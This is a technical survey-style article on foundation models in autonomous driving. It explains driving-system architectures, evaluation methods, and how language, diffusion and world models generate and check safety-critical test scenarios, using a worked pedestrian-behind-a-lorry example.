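# Foundation models in autonomous driving: generating test scenarios and making driving decisions

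## Driving systems, foundation models and the two jobs they are given

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. Since about 2023, developers of these vehicles have turned to foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, like those behind today's chatbots. Developers adapt them to many tasks by prompting or further training. These models do two jobs. Away from the road, they write, simulate and grade test scenarios, which are descriptions of a road, its users and how they move over a short time. In the car, they advise the driving system or drive the car themselves. The same kinds of model do both jobs, but under very different conditions. Understanding why that matters requires knowing how a driving system works and how engineers test it.

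### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and positioning sensors collect raw data. A localisation layer compares these data with a map to determine the position and heading of the ego vehicle, the one the system is driving. Perception then detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates the position and speed of nearby road users. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds. On that basis, the planner chooses a trajectory, the ego vehicle's positions and headings for the next few seconds, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

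Engineers like this arrangement because they can debug, improve or replace one module without touching the rest, but problems arise where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner works from abstractions that omit part of what the sensors recorded. Suppose a worker at a road closure holds up a stop paddle. If the perception module has a category for pedestrians but none for people directing traffic, the planner receives only a stationary pedestrian and cannot recover the information about the paddle. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that noise in perception also grows as it passes through the later modules.

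An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs control commands or a trajectory. The most common form of training is imitation learning, in which the training program compares the network's output with what a human driver did and adjusts every layer to reduce the difference. The driving task therefore shapes what the network extracts from the images. However, once a network that only copies people drifts slightly off the human path, it encounters situations that its data barely cover, makes more errors, and drifts further. Many developers therefore add a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the network receives rewards for safe and smooth driving, often in simulated rare situations.

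End-to-end driving systems are trained as one network, but most influential recent ones still produce some explicit maps, object lists or occupancy grids along the way. Guan and colleagues, who reasonably complain that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, still count such a system as end-to-end if the final objective of its learning is a driving action or plan. Opacity is still the main drawback, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists the lack of interpretability among the significant challenges of the approach. It helps a little if the system outputs a trajectory, because software can check it for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it. This is much harder to do with only a steering command.

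### Language models, vision-language models and world models

Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, according to *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025). Four types of foundation model matter for driving.

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text, including program code. It generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model picks one and adds it to the text. Longer answers therefore take more time to generate.

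A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connecting network aligns these with the language model's representation of words, and the language model generates an answer based on both the image and the text. LLMs and VLMs are prone to hallucination, which *Applications of Large Language Models and Multimodal Large Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as output that appears plausible but is inaccurate or fabricated.

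A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output a driving action or trajectory. Hu and colleagues write it as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (camera images, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's current speed and steering angle), F is the VLM, and H is the action head, which converts the VLM's internal result into an action a. The head may be the model's text output, which gives the trajectory token by token. It may instead compute the coordinates directly as numbers, choose the best of a set of candidate trajectories, or refine random noise into a trajectory.

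A world model predicts or generates how a scene will develop, often as video. People use the term loosely, and Guan and colleagues separate four uses: training a network to represent scenes before training it to drive, generating future camera views, scoring candidate trajectories by their predicted consequences, and serving as a simulator. They warn that success in one use does not carry over to the others. This seems right, since a model can render a convincing street and still mispredict how a cyclist responds to a car edging forward.

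### Who must watch the road, and where the system may drive

How much a driving model's mistakes matter depends on who is there to catch them. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), known as J3016, is the usual reference and defines six levels of automation by the roles of person and system. At Levels 0 to 2, the human driver must watch the road throughout, even when the system both steers and controls the speed. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sums up all three as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task, and the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can hear and act on without having monitored it. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, because the system can bring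 the car to a stable stop by itself. Any remote assistance only supplies advice.

The SAE levels describe roles and do not rank the software. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the industry's label "L2++" for systems that can handle nearly a whole urban trip under supervision. The SAE scheme has no L2++ level, and the driver of such a car has the same duty to watch as any other Level 2 driver.

Level 4 differs from Level 5 in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. An ODD can restrict the area, weather, speed, time of day or type of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Waymo's robotaxis, which Gao and colleagues say have run at Level 4 since 2018, also keep to specific urban areas. A narrow ODD makes driving easier, but unexpected events such as road closures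 can still occur on any street inside the permitted area.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation compares the trajectory a model plans from a recorded drive with the one the human driver took. The usual measures are average displacement error, which is the mean distance between planned and recorded positions, and final displacement error, which is the distance at the last position. The model's plan does not affect its next input. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in simulation or on a road, so its driving affects what input it gets next. If it enters a bend too wide, its next image shows the view from that position.

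Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they can be badly misleading. On a straight road at constant speed, a program that extends the car's current motion will land close to the recorded path without using any images. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at turns, notes that displacement errors on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, reward this extrapolation. The same measures penalise a plan that is equally safe but differs from the human driver's. Worst of all, they cannot show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop scores should count only as auxiliary indicators.

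Some benchmarks fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM takes real recordings and simulates each plan to score its safety, progress and comfort, while other road users move as recorded. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the overall scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The comparison covered only eight methods, and some ranked differently on the two benchmarks. NAVSIM's collision measure alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with closed-loop success, compared with 0.83 for its measure of progress along the route. Very cautious planners did well on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time. The better open-loop scores therefore give some indication of how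 well a method drives, but Bench2Drive is itself a simulation, and results on real roads could differ.

### Why rare situations led to scenario-based testing

Testing a driving system's safety by counting its crashes on real roads would take a discouraging number of miles. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human rate at roughly one fatality per 100 million miles. At a rate r, the chance of seeing no fatality in m miles is about e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher than the human one. Liu and Feng cite estimates ranging from hundreds of millions of miles to hundreds of billions. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) raised the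 early objection that the public would bear the risk during such testing.

Driving more hours captures rare cases too slowly to be useful. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds simulations from dashcam video, observes that even within a fixed operational design domain (ODD), each additional hour of fleet driving records mostly common scenes. Its main example of a rare case is the work zone, where temporary lane closures contradict the stored map and people direct traffic by hand.

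The rarity of dangerous situations makes driving systems harder to train as well as to test. A network learns by averaging, over many samples, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of samples, the dangerous ones, contributes anything to this average in expectation. Liu and Feng prove that averaging over all samples gives the correct direction on average, but with a variance at least 1/ρ times that of an estimate that counts only the dangerous ones. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. Their proof assumes that the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the sample is dangerous, which they think most plausible early in training, so the factor of a million is only illustrative. Still, developers need to find or create critical cases, including near misses as well as crashes, because a model must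 also learn which actions avoid a crash.

In scenario-based testing, engineers build rare situations in a simulator and run the driving system through them as many times, and with as many variations, as they like. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated dangerous variants of a highway scene more often than they occur in traffic, then weighted the results back to their natural frequency, a technique called importance sampling. This estimated the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation. Such methods work less well for longer and busier scenes because the variance of their estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

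Companies have tested driving systems in simulation on a very large scale. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) repeats Waymo's report of more than 15 billion simulated miles and Aurora's claim that it ran 2.27 million unprotected left turns in simulation before attempting one on a road. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure only the volume of testing. How useful the tests were depends on what the scenarios contained and whether the simulated traffic behaved like real traffic.

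Older methods build test scenarios from rules, expert knowledge or recorded data, and Gao and colleagues fault the results for limited diversity and unrealistic cases. Rules produce only the situations their writers thought of, and recordings contain few of the events that matter. A foundation model was trained on text about many odd situations that no test fleet has met, and it can turn a sentence, a crash report or a map into a scenario. The argument for using such models in the car is similar: a model with general knowledge might make sense of the worker with the stop paddle even if no driving log it was trained on contained one. These are reasons to try foundation models in both jobs, but they don't show that the models do either job well.

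### The two jobs compared

| | Writing and grading test scenarios | Advising the car or driving it |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes, hours or days, as the test team decides | Often a fraction of a second, as traffic dictates |
| Who can inspect the output | Engineers, before and after the test | Software, before the car acts; a supervising driver sees mainly the resulting movement |
| What an error causes | A wasted or misleading test | Possibly a wrong movement on a public road |
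| Room to discard the output | Ample, at the cost of computing and staff time | Only until the car acts, and then another plan must be ready |

This contrast has a limit, because an engineer can throw away a misleading scenario only if somebody notices that it is misleading. If the simulated pedestrians in a test set always stop at the kerb, a driving system that brakes too late for people who step out will pass every test. A developer who relies on that result can release the flaw to the whole fleet, endangering far more people than a single bad decision in one car. Generated scenarios can also affect driving more directly, since developers use synthetic cases for training as well as testing, and a driving model can learn from traffic that behaves wrongly. The advantage of using a model to generate scenarios is that there is time to find errors, and the safety case, the argument and evidence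 for release, has to show that somebody used that time to look for them.

### From text experiments to driving models, 2023 to 2026

ALVINN used a neural network to map road images to steering commands in the late 1980s, and PilotNet did so with a modern network in 2016. Language models followed in 2023. GPT-Driver gave an LLM a text description of the scene and had it write the planned trajectory, including coordinates, as text. DriveMLM used a language model for high-level driving decisions. Gao and colleagues begin their timeline of papers on foundation models for scenarios in May of the same year, so foundation models were first used for the two jobs at about the same time.

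Developers then tried several ways of connecting language to driving. LMDrive followed spoken-style instructions in closed-loop simulation. DriveVLM used a VLM to describe and analyse the scene and a conventional planner to produce the trajectory, because it is difficult to reason at length and still act in time. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, output trajectories, road layout and detected objects as text. Meanwhile, end-to-end driving without an explicit role for language was moving into commercial cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez, whose account is favourable to Tesla, date this shift to version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 2024.

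By 2025, work had shifted to making the models' language match their driving. SimLingo trained a model to align its language with its actions, and AutoVLA could switch between quick answers and longer reasoning. According to *LaWanle*, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, also used rule-based trajectory scores as rewards in a further round of training. *AutoMoT* (2026) runs reasoning and action at different rates inside one VLA, and *BLUE* (2026) explores more efficient ways to use language in a VLA. Early in 2026, NVIDIA also presented a platform that combines a world model, a large evaluation dataset and an open-source driving agent, so one supplier now offers foundation models for both jobs.

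## How language models turn a description into a test scenario

Engineers describe test scenarios at three levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) gave the usual definitions. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario restates it as quantities, such as positions and speeds, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, and only a concrete scenario can run. A logical scenario with a continuous range covers infinitely many concrete ones. To use a concrete scenario as a test, someone must also state what the car should do in it.

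### One pedestrian at three levels

In one example scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry. The pedestrian starts 3.5 metres to the right of the middle of the car's lane, hidden by the lorry.

| Level | The example |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle drives along a town street. A pedestrian steps out from behind a lorry parked on the right and crosses the road. |
| Logical | Speed of the car: 8 to 14 m/s. Distance from car to pedestrian when the pedestrian sets off: 15 to 40 m. Walking speed: 0.8 to 2.5 m/s. |
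| Concrete | Speed of the car: 12 m/s. Distance: 22 m. Walking speed: 1.6 m/s. |

The car passes the test if it does not hit the pedestrian. With the concrete values in the table, a car that kept its speed would hit them. A car that reacts within half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop (12 × 0.5 + 12² / (2 × 7)), so it stops in time. Other values from the same ranges make poor tests. If the pedestrian walks at only 0.8 m/s, the car passes before the two can meet. If the car is travelling at 14 m/s and a pedestrian walking at 2.5 m/s sets off 15 metres away, the car needs 21 metres to stop, and braking alone cannot prevent the collision. An engineer or a search program therefore has to choose values from the ranges carefully.

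Many of the systems below express logical scenarios in Scenic, which *David vs. Goliath* (2025) describes as a probabilistic programming language with a syntax close to Python's. A Scenic script defines a distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. A shortened fragment for the pedestrian might look like this:

```
param EGO_SPEED = Range(8, 14)       # m/s
param PED_SPEED = Range(0.8, 2.5)    # m/s
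param TRIGGER = Range(15, 40)        # metres

behavior StepOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > globalParameters.TRIGGER:
        wait
    take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading)
    take SetWalkingSpeedAction(globalParameters.PED_SPEED)

place = OrientedPoint following roadDirection from start for 60
lorry = Truck at place offset by 3.5 @ 0
ped = Pedestrian at place offset by 3.5 @ 6,
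    facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior StepOut()
```

The three `Range` lines define the logical scenario. The pedestrian waits until the car comes within the trigger distance, then walks across the road. Turning the sentence into this script is the hard part, but it only has to be done once, because Scenic can then generate thousands of concrete scenarios from the script with very little extra work.

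The script fixes starting values and rules of behaviour, but where the car will be two seconds later depends on the system under test. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) attributes some confusion in the field to this point and distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. It also mentions a car manufacturer that derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation, so the levels are useful in approval work too.

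An LLM can write the script for a test scenario. Text can also guide a model that generates traffic movements, or a world model that generates what the car's cameras and lidar would record.

### Writing or assembling simulator code

In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) report that asking an LLM to write a Scenic script directly from a description, such as the sentence about the pedestrian, often produced code that did not compile or that called functions Scenic does not have. They suspect that LLMs' training data contains too few Scenic examples. Their system, which newer ones have overtaken, avoids the problem by having the LLM write almost no code when a request comes in.

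ChatScene relies on the observation that Scenic scripts divide into four parts: fixed map and model settings, the behaviour of the other road user, the road geometry, and the starting position relative to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues built a library of fragments for each part except the fixed settings. They cut up example scripts by hand and paired each fragment with a short description. GPT-4 then wrote more fragments, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

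For a new test, the LLM writes a description of a dangerous situation and splits it into one sentence per part. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors close together. For each sentence, the program fetches the library fragment whose description has the closest vector. It then joins the fragments into a script and runs it in the CARLA simulator. After every ten runs, the program narrows each parameter's range to within one standard deviation of its mean in the runs that ended in a collision. If the trigger distance in those runs had a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 4, the next runs would use distances between 16 and 24 metres.

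Zhang and colleagues tested ChatScene on eight basic traffic situations, such as an obstacle ahead or an unprotected left turn, with ten routes for each. The LLM wrote five descriptions per situation. For every description and route, ChatScene simulated 50 scenes against a stand-in driving agent and kept the two collisions with the lowest overall driving scores, which left 100 scenes per situation. Three driving agents, each trained with a different reinforcement learning method, then drove through the selected scenes. The agents collided in 83.1% of these scenes on average, compared with 67.6% for the best of four older methods of generating scenarios.

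That is a clear gain over the older methods, but it is weak evidence about modern driving systems, because the agents received only four inputs: the distance to the next waypoint, their forward speed, their rate of turn and a signal for vehicles in front. Agents with so little information would struggle to avoid almost anyone who stepped out from the side of the road. More usefully, training on ChatScene's scenes from eight routes cut the stand-in agent's collision rate on the other two routes from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after training on the best competing method's scenes. The test set contained scenes from all five methods, so the agent had not simply learned to handle ChatScene's own style of scenario.

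A library also limits what a system can build. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, compiled a harder set of 123 descriptions: 52 from UN vehicle regulations, 47 from NHTSA's crash and pre-crash data, and 24 from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition. They ran ChatScene, NL2Scenic (the full-script generator from *David vs. Goliath*) and their own system, all using Gemini 3 Flash as the LLM.

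| System | How it produces the script | Scripts that ran | Match to the description, among those that ran | Time per script | Tokens per script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | Joins stored fragments | 30.1% | 36.7% | 10 s | 4,476 |
| NL2Scenic | Writes the whole script, with retrieved examples | 16.3% | 66.8% | 43 s | 20,444 |
| Chat2Scenic | Writes one part after another, with retrieved examples | 76.4% | 76.1% | 222 s | 52,339 |

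Chat2Scenic first has the LLM sort the description into spatial relations, ego behaviour, other objects and restrictions such as starting and stopping conditions. It sets the map, weather and vehicle models separately, using defaults where the description doesn't clearly specify them. The LLM then writes the code for each part in a fixed order. At every step, its prompt contains notes on Scenic syntax, worked examples, the three most similar stored fragments and all the code written so far. In the pedestrian example, the prompt for the pedestrian's code would already include the lorry's code, so the LLM could place the pedestrian relative to the lorry. ChatScene fetches its fragments separately, so a relation such as "behind the lorry" can easily be lost.

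The share of scripts that ran depended heavily on the prompt. With only the bare instruction, none ran. Syntax notes raised the share to 12%, and adding fixed worked examples raised it to 47%. The best combination, which also had the LLM reason in steps and retrieved similar code, reached 76%. When Gao, Miao and colleagues added passages from the Scenic documentation as well, the share fell to 57% and the time rose to 563 seconds. The choice of LLM also mattered a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro reached 60%, both versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 15%, and none of the open models of 20 to 30 billion parameters exceeded 2%. With the smaller models tested, the method would therefore have been of little use to a company that must keep its scenarios on its own computers.

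The 76% overstates how well the system works, because a script that runs can still show the wrong events. Human evaluators gave Chat2Scenic's running scripts 91% for road layout and 96% for weather and time of day, but only 58% for moving objects, which are usually the main part of the test. A script with the right lanes and weather would score well on most of the scale even if a pedestrian who was meant to step into the road stayed on the pavement. The time matters less, because 1,000 scripts at 222 seconds each would take about 62 hours in sequence, and a test team can wait that long or run several at once.

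Another remedy is to have the LLM fill in a template instead of writing most of the simulator code. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) uses GPT-4o to turn written requirements for automatic emergency braking into JSON, a plain data format with named fields, following a fixed template. The LLM also writes a small Python script for calculations it might otherwise get wrong, such as converting a time to collision into a distance. At 12 m/s, a required time to collision of 1.8 seconds means that the pedestrian must set off when the car is about 22 metres away. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes similar pipelines that fill templates in OpenScenario, an industry standard for scenario files. A fixed format prevents many syntax errors, but according to the survey, valid files can still contain implausible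 situations.

### Crash reports, traffic rules and operating conditions as inputs

Crash reports are an appealing source of descriptions because the events in them are real, but they leave out much of what a simulator needs. A report may describe the damage and final positions in detail but give no exact speeds or positions for the seconds before impact.

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, treat the missing values as ranges. GPT-4o mini reads the written summary, the crash sketch and the relevant traffic rules, then fills in a form describing the environment, the road, the vehicles and the rules broken. It chooses most values from lists of permitted options. Given another prompt, it checks every field against the evidence and corrects mistakes. Ordinary software then converts the form into a Scenic script, using templates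 for straight roads, curves, intersections and T-intersections.

When checked against forms written by hand for 50 cases, the LLM's entries for the environment and the road were all correct, and those for the vehicles and the broken rules were 97% to 98% correct. Each scenario then yielded 2,000 random variants, but a computer can draw any number of values from a range, and human assessors looked at only 20 samples. The converter also fills some gaps with assumptions. A car of unknown speed drives at 10 m/s, and a vehicle of unknown direction comes towards the ego vehicle, which Safa and colleagues chose as the most dangerous arrangement. These defaults keep the script running, but a tester could mistake them for facts from the report. The form's published grammar also lists only cars and trucks as road users, so it would have to be extended to cover the pedestrian example.

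*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds the site of a reported crash. It takes the coordinates from an NHTSA crash report, downloads the road network from OpenStreetMap and converts it for CARLA. It also merges separate lanes into one road, because CARLA otherwise prevents vehicles from driving the wrong way or crossing solid lines, which many crashes involve. An LLM then works backwards from the impact to propose where each vehicle started. Software checks that these positions lie on the road and that the vehicles face the right way, and returns any error to the LLM for another attempt.

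After the simulated crash, the program compares it with the report. The impact must lie within five metres of the recorded place, and each vehicle's point of impact must match to within two positions on a clock face. Each vehicle must also turn left, turn right or go straight, as reported. From 100 randomly chosen reports, Salsabil and Elbaum obtained 65 usable maps and 52 verified crashes. Seventeen reports failed because CARLA's map converter flattens overpasses, tunnels and other height differences, and 18 failed because data were missing or contradictory. In the other 13 cases, the simulated vehicles never collided. The 52 scenarios all involve two vehicles, and 23 of them are head-on crashes. The method does not yet cover pedestrians, cyclists or crashes between more than two vehicles. The yield is modest, but the checks make each verified scenario more credible than a description that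 an LLM made up.

Traffic rules specify what a driving system must not do, but not which situations would make it do so. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) combines an LLM's interpretation of Chinese and US rules with evolutionary fuzzing, a search that repeatedly alters scenarios and keeps the most promising ones. Its system, SLaFE, took 3 minutes 24 seconds to make a driving system run a red light, while the fastest of six other methods took 10 minutes 10 seconds. For a rule against hindering adjacent traffic when overtaking, SLaFE took 20 minutes 28 seconds, only 29 seconds less than the next method. The other five methods never triggered that violation, so rules about interaction between vehicles seem much harder to test than rules about lights.

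An operational design domain (ODD) specifies ranges of operating conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) explains that engineers can derive scenarios by narrowing some of the ODD's parameters, for example by having a night-time scenario start no earlier than 6 p.m. A speed limit of 50 km/h would likewise give the upper bound of 14 m/s in the pedestrian example. An LLM can help extract such limits from a written ODD, but the document doesn't describe events, so the lorry and the pedestrian still have to come from a crash report, a rule or somebody's imagination.

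### Returning a failed run for repair

When a script fails, software can send the error message to the LLM and prompt it for a correction. This works well for misspelt function names and missing brackets. Other failures produce no error message. The pedestrian script may run without errors, but the car may turn off before it reaches the lorry, or the pedestrian may start so late that nothing happens.

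*Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from known failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and has LLMs write variants of them. Software separately checks whether a variant is in a valid format, whether the simulator produced recordings, and whether the driving system failed. A variant counts as a success only if the evaluation establishes that the failure it causes has the same root cause as the original. If no variant of a failure succeeds on the first attempt, the LLM gets up to five rounds of repair.

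More rounds of repair do not always help. *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026) tested repair on SUMO, which simulates traffic across whole road networks. For requests of medium and high complexity, 30% succeeded without repair and 50% after one repair attempt, but a second attempt brought no further improvement. On the most complex requests, repair raised token use from 3,981 to 9,214. A single retry seems well worth the extra tokens, but the lack of improvement after it suggests that the remaining failures came from misunderstandings that don't show up in an error log.

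A repair loop can also produce a scenario that runs but no longer matches the request, for example if the LLM is free to remove the lorry. *AURORA* (2026), a system for joint simulations of cars and drones, limits what the LLM can change. The LLM writes only a scenario specification, which fixed software carries out. After a failed run, the LLM receives a diagnosis of the fault and may edit only the permitted parts. The repair procedure looks for changes that satisfy the worst failed condition and penalises departures from the original request. A fast approximate model screens these changes before another full simulation, and the loop ends when the run succeeds or the budget runs out. In the pedestrian example, such a system could adjust the trigger distance within its range and leave the lorry in place.

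### Steering a model that generates traffic

A script makes other road users follow rules, so they often move like machines. A diffusion model learns their movements from recorded traffic instead. It produces a trajectory for each vehicle, usually as a position, heading and speed at every time step. During training, a program gradually adds noise to recorded trajectories z⁰:

zᵏ = √(1 − βₖ) zᵏ⁻¹ + √βₖ ε

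Here ε is random noise and βₖ is a small preset amount for step k. After enough steps, only noise remains. A network learns to reverse the steps, so it can turn fresh noise into new trajectories that resemble the recorded ones.

Without further control, the network usually generates ordinary traffic. A text condition is one way to request something unusual. During training, the network receives a description with each recorded scene and learns which words go with which movements. When it generates a scene, the user's description influences every denoising step. *ECoSim* (2026) combines descriptions of the whole scene with short tags for individual vehicles' movements, because the descriptions alone control the details poorly. This approach needs many matched pairs of text and traffic, and descriptions of near-crashes are as rare as recordings of them.

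A cost function needs no such pairs. It gives a low number to trajectories that fit the request and a high number to those that don't. After each denoising step, the program moves the trajectories τ a little in the direction that lowers the cost J:

τ ← τ − α∇J(τ)

The factor α sets how strongly the request counts. Suppose the request is for a car to pull out from behind the lorry and hit the ego vehicle. J could be the smallest distance between the two cars over the scene, plus a penalty for leaving the road. Each correction then brings the cars closer together at their nearest point, while the next denoising step pulls their movements back towards recorded driving.

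Writing a cost function used to require an expert. In *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023), GPT-4 writes it from the user's request, using a few examples and some ready-made functions for converting coordinates. The diffusion model then generates the movements of all vehicles together, in ten-second simulations. In *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an LLM first sets how aggressive the attacking vehicle should be and how to weight each part of the cost. It then completes a code template, and a second LLM component tests and repairs the code. The diffusion model in *LD-Scene* works on a compressed representation of the scene to reduce computation. A decoder turns this back into trajectories using a simple model of how cars steer, so that no car slides sideways.

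Code can run without errors and still encode the wrong request, so *Controllable Traffic Simulation through LLM-Guided Hierarchical Reasoning and Refinement* (2024) returns the generated trajectories and cost values to the LLM. If the car never leaves its parking space and the cost remains high, the LLM can change the weights or rewrite the function. This is similar to repairing simulator scripts, except that the LLM responds to the car's movement instead of an error message.

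The main weakness is that following a description closely can make a scenario less realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that stronger constraints push generated scenes away from the model's training data. *ECoSim* shows the result in two examples. A vehicle instructed to brake suddenly did so regardless of the vehicles behind it, and another forced its way through dense traffic to carry out the manoeuvre in the prompt. Sometimes a tester wants this behaviour, for instance to see whether the ego vehicle keeps enough distance from a car that brakes for no reason. But if the braking car causes a crash between two simulated vehicles, the test has gone wrong before the ego vehicle is involved.

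Speed is another limit. *Learning from Risk* (2025) describes diffusion models as requiring too much computation for easy use in large-scale testing, because every sample takes many denoising steps. By contrast, drawing new values from the ranges in a Scenic script takes almost no computation. Trajectories also contain no images. They can test a planner that receives a list of objects, but testing an end-to-end system requires rendering camera frames first.

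### Generating camera and lidar data

World models can generate the sensor data directly. Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for interactive 3D environments, and trained it further to produce lidar data alongside camera images. Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo's engineers can generate scenes the company's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant on the road.

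Waymo's engineers control the simulation in three ways:

- Language sets the weather and the time of day, or requests an entirely new scene.
- A scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Driving actions determine how the ego vehicle moves, and the generated view changes accordingly.

The World Model can be controlled through driving actions, which allows closed-loop tests of the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system. Older methods reconstruct a street from recorded images, and Waymo reports that these reconstructions break down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views. The World Model generates those missing views. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have collected in the same place.

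For the pedestrian example, the layout would be more useful than the sentence. An engineer could place the lorry and the pedestrian exactly, then use language to repeat the scene at dusk or in snow. With a sentence alone, the model sets the distances, and a difference of a few metres determines whether the car can stop.

A simulator and a video model can also be combined. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) has an LLM write a Scenic script from a few examples, runs it in CARLA and converts the result into realistic driving video. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer1, a model for this kind of conversion, takes depth maps, outlines or labelled regions for each frame, and a text prompt that sets the appearance of the street. A version for driving also accepts road maps and lidar data. The simulator determines where each road user is and the video model only has to make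 the scene look real, but every mistake in the script carries over into the video.

Generated sensor data can go wrong in ways that a script cannot. In CARLA, the lorry is an object with a fixed size, and the pedestrian behind it stays hidden from every sensor it blocks. A world model has to keep the lorry's size and what it hides consistent from one frame to the next and between camera and lidar. If the pedestrian's legs appear in the lidar data while the lorry still covers them in the image, the driving system gets a warning that it would not have on a real street. Waymo acknowledges that long simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, and it uses a more efficient version of the model for them. It shows convincing videos but gives no figures for cost, speed or how closely the driving system's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road.

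## How far generated scenarios can be trusted as tests

A scenario must meet several conditions to be worth running as a test, but published results often cover only one or two, usually the number of collisions. The table lists five separate questions and illustrates them with the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked lorry.

| Question | Usual measure | How the pedestrian scenario could fail |
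|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Share of scripts that the simulator executes | The script calls a function that Scenic does not have |
| Does it match the request? | Human ratings, or comparison with a reference written by hand | The pedestrian stays on the pavement |
| Is it physically possible? | Rates of overlapping objects and off-road driving, limits on acceleration | The pedestrian goes from standing to 10 m/s in one time step |
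| Is it realistic? | Ratings by people or models, statistical comparison with recorded traffic | The pedestrian turns round in the road and runs at the car |
| Does it reveal a fault in the driving system? | Collisions, time to collision, and whether the car could have avoided the crash | The car has no room to stop |

Time to collision (TTC) is the most common measure of danger. For two vehicles in the same lane, it is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

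TTC = d / (v_rear − v_front)

A car travelling at 12 m/s, 20 metres behind one travelling at 8 m/s, has a time to collision (TTC) of 5 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the gap is not closing and the TTC is infinite. Test software usually calculates the TTC at every time step and reports the lowest value. The formula assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and direction, so it gives no warning of a car in the next lane that is about to cut in. A low TTC also doesn't show whether the driving system did anything wrong.

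*AnchorDrive* (2026) compares three scenario generators, including its own, and the results show that ranking them by collisions alone would hide other weaknesses. LLMscenario scored higher than LD-Scene for causing the intended collision (0.83 against 0.69), but its vehicles left the road more than twice as often (0.14 against 0.06). LD-Scene followed the instructions in only 55% of cases.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

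A generated scenario might have a pedestrian step out from behind a parked lorry 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 21 metres to stop. The scenario runs, matches the request, obeys physics and could happen on any street with parked lorries, but every driving system fails it. An engineer might reasonably object that the car should have passed the lorry more slowly, but then the test needs a stated requirement about speed near parked vehicles.

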